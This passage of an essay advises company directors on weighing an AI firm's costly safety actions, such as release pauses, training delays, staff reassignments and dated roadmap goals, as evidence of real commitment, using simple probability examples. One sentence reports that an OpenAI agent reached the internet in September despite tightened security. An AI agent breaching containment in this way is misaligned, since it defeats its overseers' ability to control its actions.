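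Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, or $14.57 each, so investors did not treat the delay as a cost. The rise added about $7 billion to the combined holdings of Dario and Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei couldn't have counted on this, and rumours that Anthropic's AI had found ways to defeat encryption may have contributed to the rise. But if investors come to reward delays, companies that aren't committed to safety will announce them too.

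Anthropic was also under pressure from people it had once considered allies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that more than 100 protesters gathered at its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei described the decision to pause the release as proactive. Neither Nolan nor ABC News mentions any role for the board.

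Two parts of the announcement would be harder to fake than a six-week delay. Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from teams that build models to work on safety and security. Directors can check in June whether those people are still doing that work. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for much more powerful models, so Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the one it would accept if every company had to wait.

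### Rich companies, rehearsed tests and wasted effort

An AI company can afford many signals that would ruin a smaller business. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares, so spending $50 million on outside critics would use less than 0.1% of the proceeds. Directors should therefore ask for signals that require the company to give up things that are scarce even for a rich company, such as its best engineers' time, its newest chips or its lead over rivals.

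Companies also prepare for tests they know about. According to a former worker cited in the essay on stopping dangerous work, leaders of biology laboratories generally argue for the least demanding safety category they can justify, and their staff do as little safety work as they can get away with. A board that announces it will judge the company by vetoes should expect a few inconsequential ones. It can instead vary what it asks for and look at records that people made before they knew anyone would check them. For example, old meeting notes about a delayed launch are harder to fake than a new policy.

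A sincere and expensive action can also fail to make anyone safer. OpenAI spent weeks tightening its security in August, and an agent still reached the internet in September. The money and time OpenAI spent are some evidence of its intentions, but a director has to judge the safeguards separately. OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had fixed all the weaknesses they found in its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

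A chief executive can stop a launch in one meeting, but that decision reveals little about habits lower in the company. A safety culture depends on thousands of small choices that executives never see, such as whether an engineer reports a strange log entry late on a Friday. Surveys and random checks of incident records reveal more about those choices.

### What a director should look for over several years

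A single costly action should change a director's mind only a little. Suppose a company committed to safety takes such an action in 60% of the situations that call for one, and an uncommitted company does so in 30%. A director who thinks the two equally likely should raise their estimate that the company is committed from 50% to 67% after one such action. Three actions in unrelated situations would raise it to 89%. But OpenAI's two pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra all happened within about ten weeks, under much the same public pressure. If that pressure caused all three, they should be treated as little more evidence than one would be.

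Broken promises deserve more weight. If a committed company breaks a clear promise 10% of the time and an uncommitted one 50% of the time, a single breach would lower the estimated probability that the company is committed from 89% to about 62%. These percentages are invented, but directors who write down their own will be less easily swayed by the latest announcement.

Dated, measurable goals make such a record possible. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps old goals public after the company has met or changed them. In February Anthropic said it had "moderate confidence" that by January 2027 it could build an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It reported success in October. Anthropic judges its own results, so directors should have internal audit check a few. They should also be suspicious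 if the company reports meeting every goal. A company that is 70% confident of each of ten unrelated goals has less than a 3% chance of meeting them all, so a perfect score would suggest that it had set easy goals or marked them generously.

Anthropic faces its next test in January 2027, when it must decide whether to extend the training delay. It has also promised a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Before then, the board's safety and risk committee could ask management to write down what evidence would justify starting training. If the evidence falls short and Anthropic waits, even though its shares are falling and a rival has just launched a better model, directors should become noticeably more confident in the company. They should become less confident if it rewrites the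 conditions so that it can start on time.

A safety committee can keep this record on a single page. For each costly action, it would note what the company gave up, who proposed the action, what outside pressure the company faced that week, and whether the action was still in force a year later. Directors should give the most weight to actions taken when nobody outside was asking for them and management could have carried on without anyone noticing.
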